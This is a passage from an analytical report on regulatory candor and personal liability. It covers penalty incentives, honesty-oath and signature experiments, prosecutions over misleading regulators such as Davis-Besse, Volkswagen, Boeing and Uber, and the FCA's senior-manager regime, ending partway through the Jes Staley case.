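| Penalty of 400, with candor cheaper | 5 | 20 | 6 | Candor |

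A regulator could discourage vagueness by sending back incomplete answers, asking for specific numbers or penalizing deliberate omissions, as the NRC can. If it noticed half of all vague answers and imposed a loss of 10 each time, the expected loss from vagueness would rise from 6 to 11. It could also encourage candor by reducing penalties for problems that companies report themselves, or by promising not to punish corrections made in good faith. The option to acknowledge noncompliance under New York's cybersecurity rule probably makes candor only a little less risky, because the regulator can still punish the firm.

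Lowering the cost of candor makes executives candid only if the penalty for lying is high enough. If candor cost an executive 5.5 and the penalty were still 100, she would prefer candor to the vague answer, but she would prefer lying to both because it would cost her only 5. Indemnification can have the same effect as a low penalty. If the company reimbursed three-quarters of the 400 penalty, the executive would pay 100 herself, and lying would again cost her 5.

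A heavier penalty can also discourage candor. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the regulator will mistake an honest error in a detailed answer for a lie. Raising the penalty from 100 to 400 then raises the expected penalty for an honest, detailed answer from 1 to 4. The expected penalty for a vague answer may hardly change, because it contains fewer facts that could turn out to be wrong. The regulator could avoid this problem by leaving the penalty at 100 and raising the chance of detecting a lie from 5% to 20%. The expected penalty for lying would then be 20, the same as with a penalty of 400 and a 5% chance of detection, but honest mistakes would be no riskier than before. Arlen and Kraakman also cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one, even when the expected penalty is the same.

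The example shows that harsher penalties can produce evasion, not that they usually do. It also leaves out conscience. Some executives would feel so bad about misleading a regulator that they would be candid even at a cost of 50.

### Accountability before and after a decision

To study how accountability affects thinking, psychologists typically tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others, and compare them with participants who expect to remain anonymous. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded mainly that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. They did not combine the results into a single effect size.

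People were most careful and self-critical if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would have to answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask. It also helped if they did not know the audience's opinion, since those who knew it tended to move toward it. People who learned only after committing themselves that they would be held accountable tended to defend their decision.

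An executive who knows from the start that she will be held responsible for certifying a report can ask the engineers questions while it is still a draft. If the lawyers hand her a finished report an hour before the deadline, she is more likely to look for reasons to sign it. This favors rules that name the responsible person in advance.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between accountability for how someone reached a decision (process) and for how it turned out (outcome). Process accountability is more likely to encourage careful thought. Suppose an executive has told a regulator that a braking system is reliable, and new tests suggest otherwise. She has a reason to explain the tests away if her bosses will judge her only on whether she was right, but she can change her mind without admitting failure if they will judge her on how she handled the evidence.

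Britain's test of reasonable steps is mainly a form of process accountability. However, a manager has years to build up a protective file, unlike a participant in a short experiment. The experiments therefore give better support for asking managers about their reasoning than for asking them to document it.

### The dispute over signing first

Governments became interested in the simpler idea of moving the signature on a form from the bottom to the top. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, claimed that people lied less if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form, because signing first made them think about ethics while they could still be honest.

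In the first experiment, 101 students did a puzzle task for money and then reported their income and travel expenses on a tax form, where they could exaggerate both. A third signed at the top, a third signed at the bottom and a third did not sign. Those who signed at the top claimed less than those who signed at the bottom, with an effect size of *d* = 1.05. (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) A second experiment with 60 students found an effect of 0.53.

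The third study used odometer readings from 13,488 car-insurance customers, who had a financial reason to understate how far they drove. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles on average, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

Three researchers, including one from the original team, later tried to use the idea to reduce cheating online. It kept failing, so they invited the rest of the team to help repeat the first experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants. The direct repeat had 1,235 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. They found an effect of 0.04, statistically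 indistinguishable from zero, and none of the other five studies found a significant effect.

Kristal and colleagues also reexamined the insurance data. If the company had assigned customers to the two forms at random, the groups should have started with similar odometer readings, but customers who signed at the bottom started with an average of about 75,000 miles and those who signed at the top with about 60,000. With more than 13,000 customers, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, 2021, according to Mazar (2023), one of its authors.

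Moving a signature box is therefore unlikely to make company reports more honest. Kristal and colleagues said they did not have enough evidence to claim whether a signature helps at all. Two experiments, one from each paper, compared signing at the bottom with not signing and found no difference. But a false signature in the laboratory could carry little or no penalty, while one on a Sarbanes-Oxley certification can lead to prison. The results are evidence that a signature doesn't work as a moral reminder, but they don't show whether the legal liability it creates deters false statements.

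### Which promises make people more honest

Making people promise to be honest seems to make them slightly more honest on average. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of 124 results that found an average effect of 0.27, which could be as low as 0.14 after correcting for the tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which combines several experiments, reports an effect of 0.13, although the oath made people less honest in one of them.

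Earlier studies used different oaths in different situations, so it was hard to tell which wording worked. Zickfeld and colleagues compared 21 oaths in one experiment with 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States (final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, January 2025). Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, knowing that 35% of the reported amount would go to the Red Cross as a "tax". They could underreport it without any consequences (Young 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*). Each oath had between 918 and 1,032 participants, and another 953 took no oath.

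Almost 69% of participants reported honestly even without an oath, whereas a model in which people care only about money and punishment would predict that nobody would. On average, participants who took an oath paid 86.2% of the tax they owed, and those who did not paid 82.3%, an effect of 0.09. Results for some of the individual oaths are below.

| What participants promised or acknowledged | Average share of tax paid | Participants who underreported |
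|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To be honest, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| To be honest, on their honor | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| To be honest in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| That misreporting was forbidden, and to be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The plain promise to be honest in the study, which is closest to the declaration on an ordinary form, did not have a significant effect. The most effective oath named the exact act in question, but its effect was only 0.20. Oaths that appealed to honor, trust or character had little effect.

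This is another reason to ask executives to certify specific facts. The evidence for specific wording is not conclusive, however, because none of the other oaths was significantly better than the plain promise after the same correction. Experts were also poor at predicting which wording would work best. The average predictions of 34 scientists involved in the project had a correlation of only 0.07 with the actual effects. A regulator would therefore do better to test several versions of a certification than to ask a committee to choose one.

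When and how participants took the oath also made some difference. They paid 87.4% of the tax if they took it immediately before reporting their income, compared with 85.0% if they took it before the sorting task. Retyping the oath was not reliably better than ticking a box overall, but with the most effective oath, retyping raised compliance by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for ticking a box.

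*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (2021) tested prospective managers, who are closer to the people who sign company reports. They played a game in which one player has information and sends another a message about it. Those offered a truth-telling oath sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The evidence for this overall difference is fairly weak (one-sided *p* = 0.070). The oath reduced selfish lies much more than lies that benefited both players. An executive who hides a defect to save her colleagues' jobs may not see the lie as selfish, so an oath might affect her less.

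### What the experiments leave out

Isabel Thielmann, a co-author of the oath study, says in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that it is difficult to generalize the results to real tax evasion. Generalizing them to companies' reports to regulators is even harder. The tax in the game averaged only about 24 pence per person, judging by the total that participants failed to pay. An executive may stand to lose her career, which gives her much more reason to lie than a participant had, but also much more to fear if she signs a false statement. It is not obvious which way this would change the result.

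Participants also knew the truth, because they had earned the money themselves. A manager who signs a safety report may depend on engineers she has never met. An oath may make her more honest about what she knows, but she can't disclose a failure that nobody told her about. The oath might lead her to look for such failures, but a game in which everyone already has the facts cannot measure whether it does.

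The participants had no lawyers either. A company lawyer might stop an executive from lying by explaining the penalties, or might help her write a statement that is literally true but uninformative. The lawyer's advice could easily matter more than the wording of the oath.

Most of the experiments lasted no more than an hour or so, whereas an executive may sign quarterly certifications for ten years and may barely read the text by the fortieth. If one of the earlier certifications was false, she also has a reason to keep lying. Statistical studies of real companies can follow signers for longer, but with less control over other influences.

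The tax game also required participants to report their income as a number, either correctly or incorrectly. They could not give a vague answer or obscure it with lengthy supporting material. The experiment therefore compares honesty with lying, and cannot show whether people who are afraid to lie become candid or merely vague.

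## Court cases against engineers and executives

Engineers and executives accused of misleading a regulator have usually contributed to months of letters, slides and emails. A court has to decide which statements were false and who knew they were false at the time.

### Davis-Besse: letters about a reactor lid

In August 2001, the NRC asked nuclear plant operators about cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of a reactor vessel. Leaking coolant leaves small deposits of boric acid around a cracked nozzle, and a nozzle that broke completely could shoot out of the lid. The agency wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect all their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for April 2002.

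Between September and November, the company sent the NRC letters arguing that its past inspections made it safe to wait. The argument depended heavily on a 1996 inspection. The company calculated that if the nozzles had been free of leaks then, even the worst crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size.

The plant had 69 nozzles, and the inspections had been much less thorough than the letters claimed. In its opinion in the later criminal case, the appeals court compared the company's claims with what a government expert could see on the inspection videos. The NRC (2010) attached that opinion to one of its filings.

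| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles visible well enough to meet the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The letters did not distinguish between glimpsing a nozzle and examining it properly, but all three claims were too high even if a glimpse counted.

The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the 6.5-inch-thick lid. At the deepest point, only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's coolant. They discovered the cavity by chance when one of the cracked nozzles moved.

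Several people at Davis-Besse had known about the deposits. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who led the cleaning of the lid in 2000, found that they blocked the camera at five of the lid's 18 access holes. He placed a hold on the lid that required action before the plant restarted. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, lifted the hold, stating that workers would remove all the deposits before the restart, but they did not.

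Siemaszko nevertheless wrote in his first draft for the NRC that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. Prasoon Goyal, another engineer, questioned the figure, so Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". Rodney Cook, a contractor coordinating the response, asked what "majority" meant, and Siemaszko answered 90%. Goyal objected again. The letter sent to the NRC said that the narrow gap above the lid "does not impede visual inspection".

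The people who had contributed to or reviewed each letter signed its cover document, called a green sheet. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing the first one because the letter overstated the inspections, but he eventually did. Geisen signed for himself and for his supervisor. The green sheet worked much like a sub-certification. It did not stop a misleading letter from going out, but it later helped investigators establish who had seen the letter.

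Geisen became more involved after the first letter failed to persuade the NRC. He told the agency on a conference call that staff had inspected the entire lid, and he wrote captions for photographs he called "representative". One caption described the lid in 1996 as "relatively clean". In November he showed NRC staff excerpts from the videos and controlled the playback himself. An NRC official testified that Geisen skipped parts showing large deposits and said the 2000 tape was "even worse, so I won't bother to show it to you". Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape.

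Prosecutors charged Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook under section 1001, the false-statements statute, with concealing the lid's condition and using false documents. At Geisen's trial in October 2007, the main dispute was what he knew. He accepted that the statements were false but said he had relied on Siemaszko and others. The prosecution pointed to Goyal's emails warning him about the deposits, the hold he had lifted, and an investigator's notes recording that he had admitted watching the videos. The judge allowed the jury to convict if Geisen had been deliberately ignorant. The jury convicted him on three of five counts and acquitted his co-defendant, Cook, on all counts.

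A second jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008, also on three counts, and acquitted him on two (Claims Journal, 2008). The evidence included his table of inspection results and his assurance to the NRC that he was "at peace in his soul" about the 2000 inspection (Department of Justice, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008).

Neither man went to prison. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine. The company paid $28 million in fines and community projects under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company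 to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The NRC fined the company another $5.45 million.

Prosecutors had offered to let Geisen avoid trial if he admitted knowingly causing false statements and agreed to cooperate, but he refused. Goyal and three other employees accepted similar offers, and all four testified for the government. One appeals judge thought the jury should have heard about Geisen's refusal, since an innocent person is more likely than a guilty one to refuse.

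The NRC also barred Goyal from licensed work for one year, and Geisen, Geisen's supervisor and a regulatory affairs supervisor for five years each, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*. Goyal had been the most candid person in the case, but only with his colleagues. An engineer in his position could conclude that objecting internally and then signing is the worst option, because the objection proves he knew the statement was false.

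### Two verdicts on what Geisen knew

Geisen challenged his NRC ban before a board of three administrative judges. By then, a jury had convicted him over essentially the same letters and meetings. He again conceded that his statements were false. After a five-day hearing, the board voted two to one in August 2009 to lift the ban because the NRC's staff had not shown that he knew the statements were false.

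The Commission, the five-seat body with the final say within the NRC, upheld the board's decision in August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court upheld Geisen's conviction. The two results seem reversed, because the jury convicted him on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while the board found for him even though it had to decide only whether he more likely than not knew the truth.

The appeals court and the board's majority differed partly because they weighed one piece of evidence differently. Geisen denied having watched the inspection videos in full, but an NRC investigator had noted that he admitted reviewing them in August 2001. The appeals court said the jury could have believed the investigator. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), the board's majority thought the notes were "irrefutably inconsistent" with other evidence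 about what Geisen was doing that month. The jury could also convict him for deliberately avoiding learning the truth, which the NRC's deliberate-misconduct rule does not cover.

Neither appeal decided afresh what Geisen knew, because the appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution and the Commission deferred to the board. The Commission acknowledged that the outcome "plausibly could have been different", and the trial judge had also called it a close case. Geisen's knowledge was open to dispute even though he had received written warnings, approved the letters and written some of the false text himself, so prosecutors would have a harder time proving what an executive knew if that executive had only read a summary.

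The board's decision did not let Geisen return to his career, because the terms of his probation still barred him from working for any NRC license holder. The NRC's order had taken effect immediately in January 2006, more than three and a half years before the board lifted it. His employer had agreed to cover his legal costs unless it found that he had engaged in deliberate misconduct. When he asked the government for more than $250,000 in legal fees, the board refused, partly because the NRC's staff had reasonable grounds for the case.

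Siemaszko settled with the NRC and accepted a ban until April 2010 (NRC, *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*, 2009). In September 2010, the Commission told its lawyers to review how its enforcement cases and criminal prosecutions affect each other (Vietti-Cook, memorandum, *Staff Requirements*, 2010).

### Volkswagen: an engineer, a spokesman and their superiors

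Volkswagen told US regulators for almost a decade that its diesel cars met emissions limits. The cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected official tests and turned up the emissions controls only while they ran. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 30 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped develop the software and later attended meetings at which colleagues told regulators that the cars complied. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016 and agreed to cooperate. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*.

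Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States, said he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. That August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars and did not tell them the real reason for the high emissions. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act. He received 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*.

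Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Schmidt was in the conspiracy for a few months and Liang for almost ten years. Liang's cooperation and lower rank explain at least some of the difference. Still, Schmidt's case shows that a court can punish someone severely for what he told regulators, even if he had no part in creating the underlying problem. A grand jury indicted Schmidt with five other Volkswagen executives and employees. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, but the FBI could arrest Schmidt because he had gone to Florida on vacation.

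German prosecutors charged managers with defrauding the people who bought the cars. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four of them. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences, including one of 15 months for the highest-ranking defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board. The defendants said they were scapegoats, according to *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, a page on a German financial news site, and one defense lawyer announced an appeal.

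Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, was supposed to stand trial with the four former managers, but the court separated his case because of his health. Prosecutors say he knew by May 2014 about the software used to cheat on diesel tests (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). He denies responsibility. American prosecutors have also charged him, but he has never appeared in a US court.

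Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to importing cars using false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. By 2025, fines and compensation had cost the company more than €33 billion worldwide, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025).

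### Boeing: "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)"

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the part of the FAA that decided how much training pilots would need to switch from older 737s. That decision depended on the differences between the aircraft, and Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. Forkner told the FAA that it operated only in extreme conditions outside normal flight, and the agency agreed to leave it out of its training report. In November 2016, while flying a simulator, he realized that MCAS could also operate at low speeds. He wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA, and two months later he asked officials to delete a reference to MCAS because it worked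 "way outside the normal operating envelope". MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

In 2021, prosecutors charged Forkner with wire fraud and with fraud involving aircraft parts. They said he had deceived the FAA to help Boeing obtain money from airlines, which bought the planes without knowing about the change to MCAS. The judge dismissed the aircraft-parts charges before trial. In March 2022, a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him of the rest.

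His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he had been describing a malfunctioning simulator. Other people at Boeing had discussed the expanded system with a different part of the FAA. Some Boeing engineers and FAA officials therefore knew about the change, while the people responsible for training at both organizations did not.

The message was also ambiguous. Forkner wrote that he had "lied", which sounds like a confession, but he added "unknowingly", and an unknowing false statement is not a crime. That excuse did not cover his later request to delete MCAS, so prosecutors relied on what he did after the simulator session. Jurors do not have to give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room can be sure whether they doubted that he knew the truth or that he was trying to take airlines' money.

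To settle a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The only employee to stand trial was acquitted. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, but they later made another one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

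### Uber: what the security chief left out

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating an earlier theft of the company's data. In November 2016, he testified to the agency under oath about Uber's security. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had broken into its systems. They had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the second theft. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign a nondisclosure agreement that falsely said they had taken no data. The FTC, unaware, kept negotiating a settlement over the first theft. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the second theft in November 2017 and fired Sullivan.

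Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstructing the FTC's investigation and with misprision of a felony, which means actively concealing someone else's serious crime. A jury convicted him of both in October 2022. Prosecutors asked for prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions. The court rejected several arguments, including his claim that Uber had retroactively authorized the hackers' access by signing an agreement with them.

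The obstruction charge against Sullivan focused on what he had tried to achieve, and the false nondisclosure agreement was strong evidence of that. His conviction did not depend on any false answer he gave the FTC after the second theft. A concealment charge under section 1001 would have raised the question of whether he had a specific personal duty to tell the agency about the theft. An executive who merely stayed quiet would have been harder to convict.

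Uber avoided criminal charges by admitting that its staff had failed to report the theft and by cooperating in the prosecution of Sullivan. It had paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the US states. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive in 2016, knew about the payment to the hackers and was never charged.

### Magellan Diagnostics: accusations that reached the top

Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, made devices that test blood for lead. The devices performed more than half of all such tests in the United States between 2013 and 2017, many of them on young children. A malfunction could make the result too low, so a child with lead poisoning might appear healthy.

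According to an April 2023 indictment, the company found the problem in one device in 2013, before selling it, but told the FDA much later and gave the agency a misleading account of when it found the problem. The company also allegedly hid the same problem in an older, more widely used device.

The indictment charged Magellan chief executive Amy Winslow, chief operating officer Hossein Maleknia, and director of quality and regulatory affairs Reba Daoust with wire fraud, conspiracy to defraud customers and the FDA, and selling misbranded devices. In 2024, Magellan agreed to plead guilty to two misbranding offenses and pay $42 million.

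Magellan, by far the smallest of these companies, is the clearest exception to the usual focus on middle managers. In a small business with one main product, the chief executive is much more likely to hear about a defect in it, and prosecutors have fewer layers of management to investigate.

### Cruise: a guilty record without a guilty person

Prosecutors charged Cruise over its false crash report, but no individual appears to have faced charges. The report's drafter said he had not known about the dragging, and prosecutors had no obvious equivalent of Geisen in the Davis-Besse case, who had both received the warnings and written the false text. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other leaders the following month.

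### SolarWinds: a civil suit over statements to the public

In 2020, as many as 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed updates in which Russian hackers had hidden malicious code. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for securities fraud. The civil suit concerned statements to investors and customers, not to a regulator investigating the company.

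The SEC's case centered on a statement on the company's website that it followed good security practices, such as enforcing strong passwords. Brown had promoted this statement, but he had said in an internal presentation that the company's security left its critical assets in a "very vulnerable state". The SEC wanted a fine and an order barring him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

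A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack, but let the SEC proceed with its fraud claims over the website. The SEC permanently dropped the suit in November 2025, and neither Brown nor SolarWinds paid the agency a penalty.

The suit could still affect how security staff write. The SEC used Brown's presentation, the kind of frank internal warning a company needs, as evidence that he knew the public statement was false. A security chief who wants to avoid this can correct the public statement or soften the presentation, which is easier but makes the company less safe.

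### Testing three patterns

The table sets out the American cases. It omits the German trials because they concerned fraud on car buyers under a different legal system.

| Person | Position | Main written evidence of knowledge | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Engineering manager | Warning emails and his own captions | Section 1001 | Convicted; NRC ban lifted |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Engineer | His table and the inspection videos | Section 1001 | Convicted |
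| Rodney Cook | Contractor | Drafts of the letters | Section 1001 | Acquitted |
| James Liang | Engineer | Not tested at a trial | Conspiracy | Pleaded guilty; 40 months |
| Oliver Schmidt | Senior manager | Not tested at a trial | Conspiracy and Clean Air Act | Pleaded guilty; 84 months |
| Mark Forkner | Chief technical pilot | Message to a colleague | Wire fraud and aircraft-parts fraud | Acquitted |
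| Joe Sullivan | Chief security officer | False agreement with the hackers | Obstruction and misprision | Convicted; probation |
| Magellan executives | Chief executive, chief operating officer and quality director | Records of the malfunction | Wire fraud, conspiracy and misbranding | Indicted in 2023 |
| Nobody at Cruise | | Engineer's message about the dragging | Falsifying a record (company only) | Company fined |
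| Timothy Brown | Head of security | His own presentation | Securities fraud (civil) | Suit dropped |

Prosecutors in these cases mostly charged middle managers. Magellan's Winslow and Volkswagen's Winterkorn are the only chief executives among the accused. Garrett found the same pattern in his study of 306 corporate settlements. This does not prove that prosecutors go easy on senior executives, because a large company has hundreds of middle managers and one chief executive, and the managers are closer to the engineering facts and to the regulator. Either way, an executive has less to fear if bad news stops a level or two below her.

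Written messages seem to matter more for whether prosecutors bring a case than for whether they win it. Forkner's message was the most incriminating in these cases, yet he was acquitted. The most effective documents against Geisen and Sullivan were the photo captions and the nondisclosure agreement, which they had written or approved for someone else to rely on. A careless remark made to a colleague is easier to explain away than a false document that served a purpose.

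Goyal's emails show that a written warning can also change who is liable. After Goyal sent them, Geisen could not easily say that nobody had told him about the deposits. Even if an engineer writes such an email mainly to protect himself, it can be useful inside the company if it contains specific facts, because it tells a manager who can act on them.

Davis-Besse is the only case here in which prosecutors relied on the false-statements statute, section 1001. The later cases used fraud, conspiracy, obstruction or a law specific to the product. These ten cases were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot establish a general preference for other charges, and prosecutors still bring hundreds of section 1001 cases a year. In large corporate cases, though, prosecutors have good reasons to choose other charges. Fraud and falsifying records carry longer maximum sentences, and a conspiracy charge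 can cover years of meetings without requiring prosecutors to prove that each statement was literally false.

Fraud charges have a drawback too. In Forkner's case, prosecutors had to persuade the jury that he misled the FAA as part of a scheme to obtain airlines' money. A charge under section 1001 would have been simpler because they could have focused on whether he lied to the FAA about something that mattered. But it would not have helped if the jury believed that he was merely confused about MCAS.

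### The lies that never reach a court

Prosecutors charged individuals more often in these cases than they usually do. Davis-Besse's operator, Volkswagen, Boeing, Uber, Magellan and Cruise all reached criminal settlements or pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged at least one individual in five of the six cases, compared with only 34% of cases in Garrett's much larger sample. Cases in which a person is charged attract more attention, so anyone who learns about personal liability from famous trials will overestimate how common it is.

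More seriously, courts see only the lies that somebody detected. Most of these were exposed by something the company could not control, such as a hole in a reactor, two plane crashes, a new chief executive or independent emissions tests. If the nozzle at Davis-Besse had not moved, the letters might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

The number of cases is also weak evidence about deterrence. Suppose that 100 companies would lie to a regulator if only the company could be punished, and that the authorities would catch 10% of them, resulting in ten cases. Now suppose that personal liability stops half of the companies from lying and raises the detection rate to 20% because frightened employees come forward as witnesses. The authorities would catch 20% of the remaining 50, which is again ten cases, although half as many companies lied. Nobody could tell from the court records whether the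 other 50 companies had started telling the regulator the truth or had only become vaguer.

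## Senior-manager accountability in practice

Britain's senior-manager regime has applied to thousands of named executives since 2016, and regulators have repeatedly asked firms what changed, so there is evidence of its effects that court cases cannot provide. Most of that evidence comes from the people the regime covers, because regulators have punished few of them.

### Few investigations and fewer penalties

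In 2020, the regime covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms, according to the FCA's *Freedom of Information* response that year. By then the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later reported 68 investigations since 2017, about one for every 700 firms. The FCA had closed 35 of them and issued final notices, which put penalties into effect, to only two people.

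Most of these cases end without a penalty. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in 2 senior-manager cases and closed 28 without action. The FCA opened 12 new cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 1 in the first ten months of 2024. Its chair, Ashley Alder, told a parliamentary committee that staff had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door", so some of the 28 were probably weak from the start. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that failures to take reasonable steps are too hard to prove. The number of new cases later rose slightly. According to the law firm Ashurst, 7 of a later batch of 45 investigations into individuals concerned senior managers, including 3 chief executives.

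The conduct rules apply to nearly all staff, so more investigations and fines involve them. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) reports that the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of these rules by July 8, 2025. These had led to 8 fines on individuals, 6 of them accompanied by bans, and 22 investigations were still open. About one in ten completed investigations had led to a fine, not counting penalties that the person could still appeal.

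The regime's other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020. It oversaw about 7,850 senior-manager roles, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), so it opened about one investigation for every 300 roles. The rate per person was somewhat higher, because one person can hold several roles.

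Several firms and trade bodies told the FCA that it had punished too few people and that the threat of punishment would stop deterring anyone. The FCA replied that the regime was not primarily an enforcement tool. Respondents also complained that investigations took too long and damaged careers and wellbeing. A manager may therefore fear an investigation even if she expects the FCA to clear her, but that fear gives her a reason to keep extensive records as well as to be honest.

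### Jes Staley's letter about Jeffrey Epstein

The best-known case under the regime concerns a misleading letter to a regulator. Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2019, after American prosecutors charged the financier Jeffrey Epstein with sex trafficking, the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Epstein.

Barclays replied on October 8, 2019, in a letter that Staley had approved. It stated that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that "Jes' last contact with Mr. Epstein was well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Outer Temple Chambers, whose barristers included the FCA's counsel, quotes the second statement. Staley's colleagues had expressly asked him to confirm that the wording was "fair and accurate", according to *James "Jes" Staley Ban and Fine Upheld by Upper Tribunal* (2025), a summary by the compliance-software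 company SteelEye.

Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails to him, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). They last met in April 2015 but stayed in touch by email and phone until at least October 29, about a month before Staley started at Barclays. They also had indirect contact through Staley's daughter until at least February 2017.

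As in most of the American cases, the evidence that exposed the statement came from outside the company. *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Staley's former employer, told the FCA it had a trove of documents about the relationship, and that the FCA opened an investigation two months after Barclays' letter.

In May 2023, the FCA decided to ban Staley from senior roles in finance and fine him £1.8 million. Staley, who argued that Barclays had a "clear understanding" of his ties to Epstein, challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. It ruled against him on June 26, 2025, after a 14-day trial.

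The Tribunal found that Staley was reckless because he approved the letter knowing that both statements were inaccurate, even though an experienced senior manager would obviously have realized that the FCA would rely on it and might be misled. The FCA therefore did not have to prove that he set out to deceive it, although the Tribunal also found that he had a clear motive for playing down the friendship, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025).

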